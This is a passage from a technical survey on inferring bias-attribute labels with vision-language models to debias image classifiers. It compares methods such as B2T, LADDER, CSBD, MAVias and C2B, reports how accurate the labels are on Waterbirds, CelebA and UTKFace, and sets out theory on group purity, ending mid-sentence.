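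To label images, B2T keeps the keywords with scores above 1.0 and puts them into prompts such as "a photo of a bird in the forest". Keywords from the waterbird class describe land and those from the landbird class describe water, so together they cover both values of the attribute. CelebA is less tidy: B2T found a word only for men, and Kim and colleagues used a prompt without any group name for everyone else. CLIP then labels the training images for group DRO in the usual way. ("Benchmark comparisons with human-annotated methods" has the scores, which are close to those with true labels.)

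Kim and colleagues repeated the naming step with BLIP, BLIP-2, CoCa and LLaVA, which also generate text from images. These four models and ClipCap all led to "man" for blond hair, "forest" and "bamboo" for waterbirds, and "beach" for landbirds. Only ClipCap produced "rainforest" and "lake", and it missed "boat", which the other four produced. ClipCap was also the fastest, at 0.13 seconds per image, compared with 1.90 for LLaVA.

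Changing the scoring model means choosing a new threshold. CLIP, OpenCLIP (a version trained on other data), BLIP and BLIP-2 rank the keywords in much the same order, but their scales differ. With CLIP, "man" scores 1.06 and only just passes the threshold, while "face" scores −0.28 and fails. With BLIP-2 they score 4.04 and 1.46, so both would pass the same threshold.

Captioning models can also share the classifier's shortcuts. One of the highest-scoring keywords for landbirds was "seagull", at 3.10, although gulls belong to the waterbird class. ClipCap had apparently misnamed landbirds because of the water behind them. This error is harmless because "seagull" still points to the water, but other errors might not be. In *Hide and Seek* (2026), nine of ten captioning models tended to describe a man when the picture contained a tie, and seven tended to describe a woman when it contained a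 cake. If a hair classifier failed on women in ties, captions from such a model could lead to the keyword "man", and the actual problem, the tie, might go unnoticed.

In larger datasets, B2T found biases that nobody had annotated. In ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the keyword for ants misclassified as bees was "flower". In Dollar Street, which shows household objects from countries with different incomes, the keyword for wardrobes was "cave", because wardrobes in poorer homes often stand in dark places, and the keyword for stoves was "fire". No true attribute labels were available to check these keywords against.

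### LADDER: hypotheses from sentences

A keyword can't express a relation between things, such as one object always being to the left of another. Ghosh, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *LADDER*, therefore retrieve whole sentences and have a large language model, a system trained to generate text, work out what they suggest. Their method also starts from a different place. Domino and B2T describe the images with outside models, whose features may differ from those the classifier uses. LADDER begins with the classifier's own features and translates them into the space of a vision-language model:

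$$\pi(z)=W^{\top}z+b,\qquad (W,b)=\arg\min_{W,b}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big\|W^{\top}\Phi(x_i)+b-\phi_I(x_i)\big\|^2$$

Here $\Phi(x_i)$ is the vector that the classifier computes for training image $x_i$ just before its last layer, and $\phi_I(x_i)$ is CLIP's vector for the same image. The matrix $W$ and the vector $b$ are the ones that bring the two as close together as possible on average. For one class at a time, LADDER then subtracts the mean of the wrong images from the mean of the correct ones:

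$$\Delta=\frac{1}{|D_{\mathrm{correct}}|}\sum_{x\in D_{\mathrm{correct}}}\pi(\Phi(x))-\frac{1}{|D_{\mathrm{wrong}}|}\sum_{x\in D_{\mathrm{wrong}}}\pi(\Phi(x))$$

Features that both sets share cancel out. As an invented example, suppose the space had only two directions, water and beaks, and the correctly classified waterbirds averaged (0.8, 0.5) and the misclassified ones (0.1, 0.5). The difference is (0.7, 0). A sentence about a duck on the sea, at (0.9, 0.4), would score 0.63 against this difference, and a sentence about a beak, at (0.1, 0.9), would score only 0.07.

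LADDER retrieves the highest-scoring sentences, 200 for ordinary photographs and 100 for medical images. The sentences come from BLIP captions of the validation images or, for medical images, from radiology reports, which need not belong to the images under study. The top sentences for waterbirds put gulls and ducks on the ocean or near boats, and the first five for landbirds all mention a bamboo forest. Because of the order of subtraction, LADDER finds what correctly classified images have and misclassified ones lack, so for waterbirds it finds water where B2T finds forest. This suits medical images, where an error can come from something absent. If a classifier misses a collapsed lung because the patient has no chest tube, the image may contain nothing that a caption could name as the cause.

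GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, receives these sentences without the images. The prompt includes the task (classifying bird species, for example), the type of image, and an explanation that the sentences describe features that correctly classified images have and misclassified ones lack. It leaves out the name of the dataset and words such as "water" or "gender" that would reveal the bias. GPT-4o returns a list of attributes that the classifier may be biased towards, with five sentences for testing each hypothesis.

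Labelling starts from these test sentences. LADDER averages their vectors into one vector $\bar t_H$ for each hypothesis $H$ and computes

$$s_H(x)=\pi(\Phi(x))^{\top}\,\bar t_H$$

for every image. It converts this score into a probability, and the image gets the pseudo-bias label 1 if the probability is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise. If the conversion is the usual logistic function, 0.5 corresponds to a score of zero, so everything depends on where zero lies. The gull in the earlier example had positive similarities to both the water and the land prompt, and with unadjusted scores it would get a 1 for each.

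LADDER also tests each hypothesis. Images that score low on an attribute form an error slice only if the classifier's error rate on them exceeds that of the whole class by at least 10%. For example, the classifier got 97.3% of waterbirds in flight right, but only 68.6% of other waterbirds. The benchmark doesn't annotate flight, so LADDER may have found a second bias. But the flight labels come from similarity scores, and if sentences about flying birds also mention the sea, part of the gap could still be due to the water background.

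For each hypothesis LADDER then builds a balanced set from held-out validation images and fits a new last layer, or head, as DFR does with human labels. The result is one head per hypothesis, all on top of the same network. A new image goes to the head whose hypothesis fits it best:

$$H^{*}=\arg\max_{H}\ s_H(x)$$

The user therefore doesn't have to know how many biases there are. However, the hypotheses are often narrower than the attribute behind them. In the cat-versus-dog task, where the bias attribute is indoors or outdoors, the closest hypotheses were televisions, windows and beds for cats, and motion, leashes and beaches for dogs. A person can infer indoors and outdoors from these, but a label based on "television" wouldn't identify a cat in a hallway as indoors.

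To test whether the language model adds anything, Ghosh and colleagues pasted a yellow and a red box onto bird photographs. In 95% of the training images of one class, the yellow box was to the left of the red one, and in the other class the positions were random. A tool that records only which objects are present couldn't find this shortcut, because both boxes appear in every picture. GPT-4o's first hypothesis was the relative position of the boxes. The test favoured LADDER in one respect, because the captions, which GPT-4o also wrote, described where the boxes were. With less detailed captions, LADDER might not have found the shortcut.

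On the standard benchmarks the choice of captioning model made less difference. Across BLIP, BLIP-2, ClipCap and GPT-4o, worst-group accuracy after retraining varied by 1.7 points on Waterbirds and 2.9 on CelebA. Ghosh and colleagues also tried a version without retrieval, in which LLaVA describes the correctly classified images and the language model looks for a pattern in the descriptions. It did about as well on ordinary photographs. ("Studies in medical and satellite imaging" covers the medical results, which were less even.)

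LADDER can also look for biases that aren't visible in the image. For mammograms, Ghosh and colleagues gave GPT-4o the records attached to each image, such as the patient's age and the machine used. The labels then come from these records, so only naming the bias depends on a model. A hospital with such records could use LADDER to check for differences between machines or sites.

### Starting from the training captions: CSBD

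The methods so far need a trained classifier and its mistakes. Zhang, Fryer and colleagues (2025), in *Common Sense Bias Modeling for Classification Tasks*, look for correlations in the dataset before any training. Their method, CSBD, takes a caption for every image, splits it into noun phrases such as "a big smile", and clusters phrases with similar meanings into features. An image has a feature if its caption contains one of the phrases. For each pair of features CSBD computes the phi coefficient, which is 1 if they always occur together, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one occurs exactly when the other doesn't:

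$$\varphi=\frac{x_{11}x_{00}-x_{10}x_{01}}{\sqrt{x_{1*}\,x_{0*}\,x_{*1}\,x_{*0}}}$$

In this formula $x_{11}$ is the number of images with both features, $x_{00}$ the number with neither, and $x_{10}$ and $x_{01}$ the numbers with only the first or only the second. The terms under the root are the totals with and without each feature. If captions mentioned the type of bird and the background correctly every time, the Waterbirds training set would give

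$$\varphi=\frac{1057\cdot 3498-56\cdot 184}{\sqrt{1113\cdot 3682\cdot 1241\cdot 3554}}\approx 0.87$$

Correlations in natural photographs can be far weaker. In MS-COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, the correlation between kites and people is 0.10, because people appear in 92.4% of the kite pictures but also in many others. Even so, a kite classifier was more accurate on kite pictures with people (97.9%) than on those without (94.7%).

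A person reviews the strongest correlations and picks out the spurious ones, because many are harmless, such as the one between visible teeth and a smile. CSBD then adjusts how often it samples each image during training, so that the spurious feature is equally common with and without the class. Phrases in the captions supply the names of features, and each image is labelled by whether its caption mentions the feature. This labelling takes little effort but depends on what the caption writer chooses to mention, who may include the kites and leave out the crowd below. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that single descriptions can be noisy. Captions by LLaVA gave broadly the same correlations as human ones.

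### MAVias: tags instead of groups

*MAVias* (Sarridis, Koutlis and colleagues, 2025) does not use groups at all. An image tagging model, RAM, labels each training image from a vocabulary of 4,585 tags. The tags for a duck on a pond include "beak", "duck", "lake" and "reed". GPT-4o then picks out the tags that are irrelevant to the class, and these form the list of potential biases. It is instructed to treat physical parts and defining features as relevant, and backgrounds, lighting and other objects as irrelevant, so it should pick "lake" but not "beak".

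The language model can only sort tags that RAM has already attached to a real image. The sorting doesn't use the classifier's mistakes, and a tag judged irrelevant to the class is listed as a potential bias whether or not it correlates with the class. Sarridis and colleagues checked GPT-4o's selection of relevant tags by hand. On Waterbirds, its precision was 96.1% and its recall 79.0%, so about a fifth of the tags that help define the class were listed as potential biases.

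All irrelevant tags of an image go into one phrase, "a photo of" followed by the list, which OpenCLIP turns into a vector. This vector takes the place of a pseudo-bias label. During training, a small extra layer turns it into scores for the classes, $z_{\mathrm{tag}}$, and these are added to the classifier's own scores, $z_{\mathrm{main}}$:

$$z=z_{\mathrm{main}}+z_{\mathrm{tag}},\qquad L=\mathrm{CE}(z,y)+\frac{\alpha}{2}\big(\|z_{\mathrm{main}}\|-\lambda\|z_{\mathrm{tag}}\|\big)^2$$

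The first part of the loss is ordinary cross-entropy on the combined scores. If the tags alone predict the right class, this loss is small and the image has little influence on the classifier. Suppose there are two classes and the classifier still scores them equally. An image whose tags favour the right class by 3 points has about a twentieth of the influence of one whose tags favour the wrong class by 3. Waterbirds on land therefore count for more, although nobody has labelled them as a group. The second part, with settings $\alpha$ and $\lambda$, keeps either set of scores from dominating the other. After training, MAVias discards the tags and the extra layer.

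MAVias needs class labels for its training images, but not captions or a separate search for mistakes. It does depend on RAM's tag vocabulary. On Waterbirds, its worst-group accuracy was 93.7% with all the tags, 91.1% with 30% of them, and 79.4% with 20%.

### Classifier-to-Bias: no labelled images at all

Someone who downloads a trained classifier may have neither its training data nor a labelled test set. *CLASSIFIER-TO-BIAS*, or C2B (Guimard, D'Incà et al., 2025), works from a description of the task and the names of the classes. Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small language model, proposes attributes for each class and possible values for each attribute. For birdhouses, it suggested attributes such as colour, location and shape, with rectangular, cylindrical and spherical as the values for shape.

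The language model then writes a caption for each combination, such as "a photo of a spherical birdhouse". C2B retrieves 20 images per caption, either with CLIP from a collection of 12 million web images called CC12M or through the search engine Bing. Each image takes both its class and its attribute value from the caption that retrieved it. C2B runs the classifier on these images and scores each value $b_j$ of an attribute with $m$ values:

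$$\phi_j=A(b_j)-\frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{k\neq j}A(b_k)$$

where $A(b_j)$ is the accuracy on images with that value. If the accuracies for the three shapes were 90%, 80% and 50% (invented figures), rectangular birdhouses would score 0.25 and spherical ones −0.35. In Guimard and colleagues' experiment, one classifier did indeed do better on rectangular birdhouses and worse on spherical ones.

C2B detects biases but doesn't correct them. Guimard and colleagues compared it with B2T on CelebA, counting a bias as real if an annotated attribute changed accuracy by more than five points. With Bing, C2B found 12.3% of these biases in the right direction, meaning that it correctly identified which images the classifier handled worse, and B2T found 4.5%. Both figures are low, partly because a proposal counted only if its wording closely matched the annotation. A more serious problem is that C2B often gets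 the direction wrong. On ImageNet-X, a version of ImageNet's validation set with 16 annotated factors, C2B with CC12M found about 11% of the biases in the right direction and 11 to 12% in the wrong one, so it identified the direction of the real biases it found no better than chance.

The labels are a likely cause. Guimard and colleagues tested CLIP's retrieval on CelebA, where the attributes are known, and even among the top-ranked images, only a little over 40% matched a combination of attributes. So the biases that C2B names may be worth following up even where its scores are unreliable.

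### The methods compared

| Method | What names the attribute | What labels the images | Text needed | Images needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP with prompts | A person | CLIP | A phrase for each value | Training images |
| Domino | The phrase closest to a cluster | Membership of the cluster | A stock of phrases | Validation images with classes |
| B2T | Keywords from captions, filtered by CLIP | CLIP, with keywords as prompts | Captions of the wrong images, from a model | Validation images with classes |
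| LADDER | GPT-4o, from retrieved sentences | Similarity to GPT-4o's test sentences | Captions, or reports from the same field | Training and validation images with classes |
| CSBD | Phrases from captions, selected by a person | Mention in the caption | A caption for every training image | Training images |
| MAVias | RAM's tags, filtered by GPT-4o | RAM's tags, as one vector per image | A vocabulary of tags | Training images with classes |
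| C2B | Llama 3.1, from the task description | The caption used to find the image | A description of the task | A large unlabelled collection |

None of these methods requires a person to label the bias attribute, but all of them rely on models trained on text and images of similar things. Kim and colleagues warn that captioning models trained on web data may have little to offer for medical or satellite images. LADDER instead uses vision-language models trained specifically for chest X-rays and mammograms. For mammograms, researchers and a radiologist created the sentences by filling in templates with annotated findings.

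### Deciding what counts as a bias

A name that fits the mistakes doesn't always describe a bias. In ImageNet, B2T found the keyword "bee" for the class "fly" because people had mislabelled pictures of bees as flies. Balancing the training data between flies with and without "bee" would have made no sense. B2T found "desk" for computer mice because the pictures also showed a desktop computer, so more than one label was reasonable.

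Newer work automates more of this decision. *ConceptScope* (2025) sorts the visual concepts in a dataset into those that define the class, those that are only context and those that are biases, using descriptions written by a language model. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) describes a program that writes several hypotheses about a classifier, tests them in experiments and revises them based on the scores, then outputs a description such as a preference for white dogs. Such a program can rule out a named attribute that doesn't affect the classifier, which MAVias does not do before training.

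Experiments can't settle whether a dependence is legitimate, though. A doctor may want a classifier to use a patient's age for one diagnosis and ignore it for another. Kim and colleagues leave the final judgement to the user. Ghosh and colleagues have experts such as clinicians approve the biases that LADDER finds before any retraining, and they acknowledge that this step is subjective.

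## How accurate the labels are

For debiasing, a labeller has to be right about the images that break the correlation, and its average accuracy can be high even when it gets those images wrong. A program that ignored the background and labelled every landbird "land" and every waterbird "water" would be right for 95% of the Waterbirds training images, but it would assign no images to either minority group. The most useful comparisons between model-made and human labels therefore give the accuracy for each group.

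### CLIP and trained labellers on Waterbirds

In an appendix to their PG-DRO paper, Ghosal and Li checked CLIP's hard labels against the recorded backgrounds, and did the same for two labellers trained on human background labels. The supervised labeller learned only from labelled validation images, while the semi-supervised one, from SSA, also used the unlabelled training images.

The table gives accuracies in per cent. The last two columns give the purity of the two inferred minority groups, which is the share of each group's members that truly belong to it. Purity follows from the accuracies and the sizes of the training groups.

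| Labeller | Human labels used | Landbird, land | Landbird, water | Waterbird, land | Waterbird, water | Purity, landbirds on water | Purity, waterbirds on land |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | None | 97.3 | 88.6 | 83.9 | 98.3 | 63 | 72 |
| Supervised | Validation set | 95.1 | 96.7 | 92.8 | 97.1 | 51 | 63 |
| Supervised | 5% of validation set | 89.4 | 94.1 | 96.4 | 90.7 | 32 | 35 |
| Semi-supervised | Validation set | 94.7 | 96.2 | 92.8 | 96.4 | 49 | 58 |
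| Semi-supervised | 5% of validation set | 83.7 | 95.1 | 91.1 | 93.3 | 23 | 42 |

CLIP's error rate was higher in the minority groups. It mislabelled about 2 to 3% of the images in each majority group, but 11% of the landbirds on water and 16% of the waterbirds on land. These figures probably describe the training set, because they match correct labels for 163 of its 184 landbirds on water and 47 of its 56 waterbirds on land. The semi-supervised labeller with the full validation set mislabelled only four of the 56 waterbirds on land, compared with nine for CLIP.

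CLIP does better in the purity columns, however. Landbirds on land outnumber landbirds on water by 19 to 1, so a small error rate on the larger group puts many images in the smaller one. The semi-supervised labeller got 5.3% of the landbirds on land wrong, which adds about 185 images to a group with 177 correctly labelled members. CLIP adds about 94. CLIP thus finds fewer of the minority images but mixes fewer others in with them. ("Theory of debiasing with inferred and imperfect labels" covers which of these errors does more harm.) CLIP also took only 0.2 hours, compared with 7.3 for the semi-supervised labeller.

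CLIP recognised land backgrounds 97.3% of the time behind landbirds but 83.9% of the time behind waterbirds. Ghosal and Li attribute the weaker result to ambiguous images, which simple prompts can't capture well. Some backgrounds do show both land and water, but this can't be the whole explanation. The land backgrounds are bamboo and broadleaf forests whichever bird is in front of them, and the gap was only 2.3 points for the supervised labeller with the full validation set. It seems more likely that the bird itself influences CLIP, with a duck making a picture more similar to the word "water" even in a forest. If so, CLIP uses the bird to identify the background, which is the reverse of the classifier's shortcut, and it is most likely to fail on the images that debiasing needs most.

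### Clustering and error-based labels

In 2025, Jiang and colleagues compared CLIP with two ways of labelling images without text: clustering the image features, and treating the images an ordinary classifier gets wrong as the minority group. The table shows labelling accuracy in the worst group, in per cent. The number before the slash is for CLIP's large ViT-L/14 image network, and the one after it is for the smaller ResNet-50.

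| Source of the labels | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP with prompts | 72.0 / 68.1 | 97.1 / 95.8 | 85.3 / 84.9 |
| Clusters of features | 17.9 / 57.1 | 62.4 / 95.5 | 13.3 / 16.8 |
| Classifier's mistakes | 16.1 / 5.4 | 16.5 / 12.9 | 40.3 / 37.2 |

Random guessing would be about 50% accurate. Clustering fell well below that in three of the six cases, probably because the clusters followed something other than the bias attribute. With the ResNet-50 on CelebA, clustering was nearly as accurate as CLIP, so those clusters must have followed gender. A user without labels to check against couldn't tell whether the clusters had followed the bias attribute.

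Error-based labels can be more accurate than they are in this comparison. JTT's error set contained most of the waterbirds on land because Liu and colleagues used human validation labels to choose when to stop training. A classifier that trains for longer gets more minority images right, and the method then mislabels those images as majority. The comparison is still reasonable for a user with no bias labels, who can't choose the stopping point this way.

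### Why the two Waterbirds figures differ

CLIP's worst-group accuracy is 83.9% in one paper and 72.0% in the other. The version of CLIP is probably not the main reason for the gap. Ghosal and Li don't name the version they used, but the two that Jiang and colleagues tested were only 3.9 points apart, despite differing greatly in size and design.

Differences in the prompts could easily account for the gap. Jiang and colleagues' prompts, such as "a photo of a bird on water", describe where the bird is, and a woodpecker pasted in front of a lake isn't obviously *on* the water. Ghosal and Li's prompts describe only the attribute, using "male" and "female" for CelebA. Wording also strongly affected the labels in the TIE* experiments.

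The papers may also have used different images. In Jiang and colleagues' table, the Waterbirds figures for clustering and for the classifier's mistakes all correspond to whole numbers of images out of the 56 waterbirds on land in the training set. The 72.0% for CLIP doesn't correspond to a whole number out of 56, or out of the 184 landbirds on water. Either CLIP's worst group was one of the majority groups, which would suggest that a prompt fitted that group badly, or the figure comes from another part of the dataset. Chance also matters in a group of only 56 images, where one image changes the accuracy by 1.8 points and the standard error of the 83.9% is about 5 points. The different prompts are the most likely cause of the difference, but neither paper reports enough to separate their effect from that of the choice of images. A user who writes new prompts for a new dataset should expect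 similar uncertainty.

### BLIP on clothes, faces and birds

Many properties besides background and gender could mislead a classifier. Kabra and colleagues tested BLIP on many of these when they evaluated GELDA, using existing human annotations for DeepFashion (photographs of clothing), CelebA and CUB-200, the source of the birds in Waterbirds. BLIP's average AUROC for distinguishing images with an attribute from those without it was 0.78 on DeepFashion, 0.74 on CelebA and 0.70 on CUB-200, where 0.5 is chance. The object detector OWLv2 scored 0.65, 0.71 and 0.67.

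The scores behind the averages vary widely. In CelebA, BLIP reached an AUC of 0.99 for "male" and for eyeglasses, and 0.96 for blond hair, but only 0.43 for a big nose and 0.25 for high cheekbones. A score of 0.25 means that BLIP usually ranked faces without the annotation above faces with it. Among fabrics, it recognised leather (0.92) much better than cotton (0.59). For birds, it did fairly well on colours but poorly on details of a single part, such as the wing or tail. The AUC measures only the ranking of the images. Turning the ranking into labels also requires a cut-off, and a bad one can produce many wrong labels even when the ranking is good.

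Kabra and colleagues also tested BLIP on properties that nobody had annotated. Twelve people labelled between 231 and 348 images from each of four datasets, choosing from the same lists as BLIP. Their labels mostly matched BLIP's for backgrounds (a bird's habitat or a car's location). The labels matched less well for the colour schemes of computer-generated living rooms and for clothing styles, where one label was often "bohemian" and the other "vintage", or one "formal" and the other "minimalist".

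The annotators also had trouble with style and colour scheme, reaching no consensus on 33.6% and 28.4% of the images respectively, compared with 16.5% for habitat and 12.6% for car location. Part of BLIP's apparent error on style and colour scheme must therefore come from the categories themselves. Even habitat was harder to label than the land-or-water choice in Waterbirds. For 23.4% of the bird photographs, at least one annotator found that none of the five habitats fitted.

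### Gender, age and race

Demographic labels raise a similar problem, since a photograph doesn't always show a person's recorded age, race or gender. *Leveraging vision-language models for fair facial attribute classification* (Zhang and Chunara, 2024) compared labels from three models with the recorded attributes in CelebA and UTKFace, a collection of about 23,000 faces that includes children. CLIP matched each face with prompts, while GPT-4o and LLaVA-NeXT answered a question about the person.

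The measure was the adjusted Rand index, which compares two ways of dividing the same images into groups. It is 1 if they are identical and close to 0 if they match no better than chance. For two groups of equal size with equal error rates, it is approximately

$$\mathrm{ARI}\approx(2p-1)^2$$

where $p$ is the share of images with the right label. An index of 0.45 then means that about 84% of the labels are right, and 0.95 means about 99%.

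| Model | Gender (CelebA) | Gender (UTKFace) | Age (UTKFace) | Race (UTKFace) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.947 | 0.771 | 0.452 | 0.553 |
| GPT-4o | 0.923 | 0.803 | 0.615 | 0.710 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 0.962 | 0.799 | 0.593 | 0.512 |

Gender was easier to label in CelebA, which Zhang and Chunara attribute to its lack of children. Both newer models did better than CLIP at separating people aged up to 35 from older people, but only GPT-4o did better on race. CLIP's results again depended on wording. Its index for gender in UTKFace was 0.77 with "woman" and "man" but 0.66 with "lady" and "gentleman", which suit adults better than children.

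To see which images were mislabelled, Zhang and Chunara trained an ordinary classifier to recognise blond hair in CelebA and measured its loss on blond men, the group it handles worst. The loss averaged 1.23 for men whose gender the vision-language models labelled correctly and 0.0003 for those they mislabelled. CLIP and the hair classifier may both associate long hair and heavy makeup with women. The hair classifier also associates women with blond hair, so it would get the hair colour of men with these features right. The wrong labels therefore fell mostly on images that didn't need extra weight.

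The pattern was weaker in UTKFace. A gender classifier had its highest loss on people aged 35 or under, averaging 0.538 for those with the right age label and 0.179 for those with the wrong one. Among older people the order was reversed, at 0.128 and 0.203. An age classifier had its highest loss on white people, averaging 0.159 for those with the right race label and 0.103 for those with the wrong one. So the finding holds for the group with the highest loss in each test, but not for every group. It also may not carry over to Waterbirds. If the bird causes CLIP's errors, CLIP could mislabel the background of a duck in an obvious forest, and the forest would still mislead the classifier.

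### Newer models and errors in the human labels

All these scores count any disagreement with the human labels as the model's mistake, but the human labels can be wrong too. CelebA's labels are a known problem. *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values* (2022) found that people could mark only 12 of its 40 attributes with at least 95% consistency. Even for those 12, the error rates in the published labels varied greatly, and some seemed high for training data. *Identifying Incorrect Annotations in Multi-Label Classification Data* (2022) lists faces with inconsistent labels for hats, beards and eyeglasses, which should be among the easiest attributes to judge.

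Lu and Zhong (2024), in *Can Vision-Language Models Replace Human Annotators*, found that LLaVA-NeXT's labels for 1,000 CelebA images agreed with the original labels 79.5% of the time. Adding new human annotations for the disputed cases and taking a majority vote raised the agreement to 89.1%, so the vote sided with the model on nearly half of its apparent errors. However, this procedure can only raise the score, because nobody rechecked the labels on which the model and the original annotator agreed, where both could have been wrong.

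More recent models also find things that annotators missed. Hrynenko, Baranouskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Which private attributes do VLMs agree on and predict well?*, asked Qwen2.5-VL, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 whether each of 67 attributes was present in 8,000 photographs. The attributes concern privacy, such as whether a picture reveals somebody's age group or gender, and the original annotators had labelled about 7,000 images each. The models rarely missed an attribute that the annotators had marked, but they reported many that the annotators hadn't. For each of five attributes, Hrynenko and colleagues inspected 50 images in which all three models reported the attribute and the annotators hadn't. The models were right in 64% of these cases for age group, 70% for spectators, 40% for a partly visible face, 22% for hair colour and 18% for gender. Many of their errors involved statues, drawings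 and dolls. How often the models are right when they disagree with human labels can thus vary widely between attributes, and someone has to check the images again to find out. All three models were small, with 4 to 11 billion parameters, and larger ones may make fewer such mistakes.

Having several people label each image gives a more reliable standard for checking labels. *Face4FairShifts* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) evaluated GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 and Kimi on photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, using a majority vote among at least three annotators per face. A vote corrects one annotator's mistake, but not a misunderstanding that most annotators share. Waterbirds needed no annotators, but its background labels give only the type of scene, so a forest photograph with a river in it still counts as land.

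Some studies compare only how often each label occurs. *SPELUNKA* (2026) introduces a tool for finding unexpected associations in image collections. With several captioning models, the tool's label frequencies closely matched the true frequencies of different kinds of jewellery. Errors in opposite directions can cancel out in such a test. Ghosal and Li's figures imply that CLIP labelled 72.8% of the Waterbirds training images as land, close to the true 74.1%, although more than a third of the landbird images it labelled as water really showed land.

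### Common and less common attributes

CLIP and BLIP were trained on many examples of gender, forests and open water, which are common in captioned pictures on the web. Generated images can be even easier to label. In *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (2026), CLIP identified race correctly in 95 to 96% of 1,832 generated faces and gender in over 99%. The test used only four racial categories and left out Middle Eastern and Latino faces because classifiers often confuse them with others. In *When Cars Have Stereotypes* (2025), a human checker agreed with 960 of 1,040 attribute values that a model had assigned to generated objects. Most disagreements came from unclear categories, such as whether "surface material" referred to a product or to the table under it.

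Labels for finer attributes are much less accurate. *ReSAGE-PAR* (2026) tests automatic labels for details of pedestrians. The method compares how well an image fits phrases for and against each attribute, learns the cut-off from real photographs, and then labels generated images. Accuracy averaged about 45 to 54%, although the change from real to generated images may explain part of the low score. Cheekbones, bird wings and pedestrians are still everyday subjects. Mammograms are far rarer on the web, and their captions, where they exist, use specialist vocabulary, so high accuracy on gender or backgrounds is weak evidence that labels for mammograms would be accurate.

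## Theory of debiasing with inferred and imperfect labels

A method that labels images for a bias attribute without human help needs another source of information about that attribute. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) proved in *ZIN* that the training images and their class labels are not enough. Several features may predict the class, and without further information it is impossible to tell which of them will still predict it on new data.

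### Two features that nobody can tell apart

Their example has two features, $X_1$ and $X_2$, and a class $Y$, all of which are either 0 or 1. The training set mixes images from two sources in equal parts, say two hospitals, without a record of which image came from which. Over the whole set, the features match the class in these proportions:

| | $X_2$ matches $Y$ | $X_2$ doesn't match $Y$ |
|---|---|---|
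| $X_1$ matches $Y$ | 63.75% | 11.25% |
| $X_1$ doesn't match $Y$ | 21.25% | 3.75% |

So $X_1$ matches the class in 75% of the images and $X_2$ in 85%. Two different situations lead to exactly this table:

- $X_1$ is the real feature and matches the class 75% of the time at both hospitals. $X_2$ is a shortcut that matches 80% of the time at one hospital and 90% at the other.
- $X_2$ is the real feature and matches the class 85% of the time at both hospitals. $X_1$ is a shortcut that matches 80% of the time at one hospital and 70% at the other.

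If the user knew which hospital each image came from, they could see which feature's match rate changes between hospitals. Collecting more images wouldn't help, because the table would stay the same.

Lin and colleagues built both situations from handwritten digits, with shape as $X_1$ and colour as $X_2$. The table shows accuracy, in per cent, on test images where the shortcut matched the class only 10% of the time. EIIL infers the sources using a biased model, and IRM (invariant risk minimisation) searches for features that relate to the class in the same way in every known source.

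| Method | Knows the sources | Shape is the real feature | Colour is the real feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 14.5 | 80.1 |
| LfF | No | 21.2 | 74.2 |
| EIIL | No | 67.2 | 17.8 |
| IRM | Yes | 66.4 | 84.7 |

Every method that wasn't given the sources failed on one of the two datasets. Lin and colleagues' theorem generalizes this example by showing that another process, with different real features, could always have produced the same images and classes. Methods such as LfF and JTT can still work, but only when their assumption about the shortcut holds. They usually assume that a network learns the shortcut first.

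Lin and colleagues get outside information from variables recorded with each image, such as its time or place. In one test on CelebA, the task was to recognise smiles and the shortcut was gender. They withheld gender and gave their method other annotated attributes, such as "young" and "eyeglasses". Accuracy in the worst test setting was 47.6% with one of these attributes, 63.5% with four and 67.3% with seven. ERM reached 47.6%, and IRM with gender reached 75.0%.

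Han and Zou (2024), in *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation Requires Preciser Group Inference*, use a comparison set in which the groups have different proportions than in the training set. Their method, GIC, looks for a feature that predicts the class well in the training set but less well, or differently, in the comparison set. The two-hospital example has no such comparison set, although they describe the method as needing no additional information. They also suggest making one by resampling the training set unevenly, but this adds no new information, so it can work only if the resampling happens to change the right correlation.

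With CLIP, the outside information is the prompt and what CLIP has learned from captions about the prompt's words. CLIP computes the label from the image alone, so the label doesn't measure anything new. It picks out one of many features, which the user has already decided is the shortcut. Prompts for red and green would help on the digits whose shape is the real feature, but they would push the classifier away from the real feature on the digits where that feature is colour, even though CLIP's labels would be just as accurate.

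### The purity of an inferred group

Once the attribute has a name, the next concern is how many wrong images end up in the minority group. Suppose minority images make up a share $p$ of a class. The labeller recognises a share $t$ of them and mislabels a share $f$ of the majority images as minority. Of all the images in the class, a share $pt$ then enters the inferred minority group correctly and a share $(1-p)f$ by mistake. The purity of the group is

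$$\pi=\frac{p\,t}{p\,t+(1-p)\,f}$$

With the accuracies that Ghosal and Li measured for CLIP on Waterbirds, the formula gives the following:

| Inferred group | True members | Others | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on land | 83.9% of 56 = 47 | 1.7% of 1,057 = 18 | 47 of 65 = 72% |
| Landbirds on water | 88.6% of 184 = 163 | 2.7% of 3,498 = 94 | 163 of 257 = 63% |

A much weaker labeller might have $t=60\%$ and $f=40\%$. With $p=5\%$, a class of 1,000 images has 50 in the minority, and the labeller finds 30 of them. It also adds 380 of the 950 majority images. Purity is 30 out of 410, or 7%, barely above the 5% expected from random selection.

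Written as odds, the formula is simpler:

$$\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}=\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{t}{f}$$

At $p=5\%$ the odds start at 1 to 19, so $t$ has to be 19 times as large as $f$ for half of the inferred group to be correctly labelled. For CLIP, $t$ is about 49 times $f$ among waterbirds and 33 times among landbirds. For the weak labeller it is 1.5 times. A labeller that is right 90% of the time in both groups has a ratio of 9, which gives a purity of only 32%.

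Purity depends mostly on $f$. If $f$ is zero, the group is perfectly pure even if the labeller finds few of its members. Purity alone can make a labeller look better than it is, so $t$ should be reported with it.

### From purity to the group loss

Suppose first that errors are random within each true group, so that the mislabelled images are typical of their group. If $L_{\min}$ and $L_{\mathrm{maj}}$ are the average losses of the true minority and majority, the inferred minority group has the average loss

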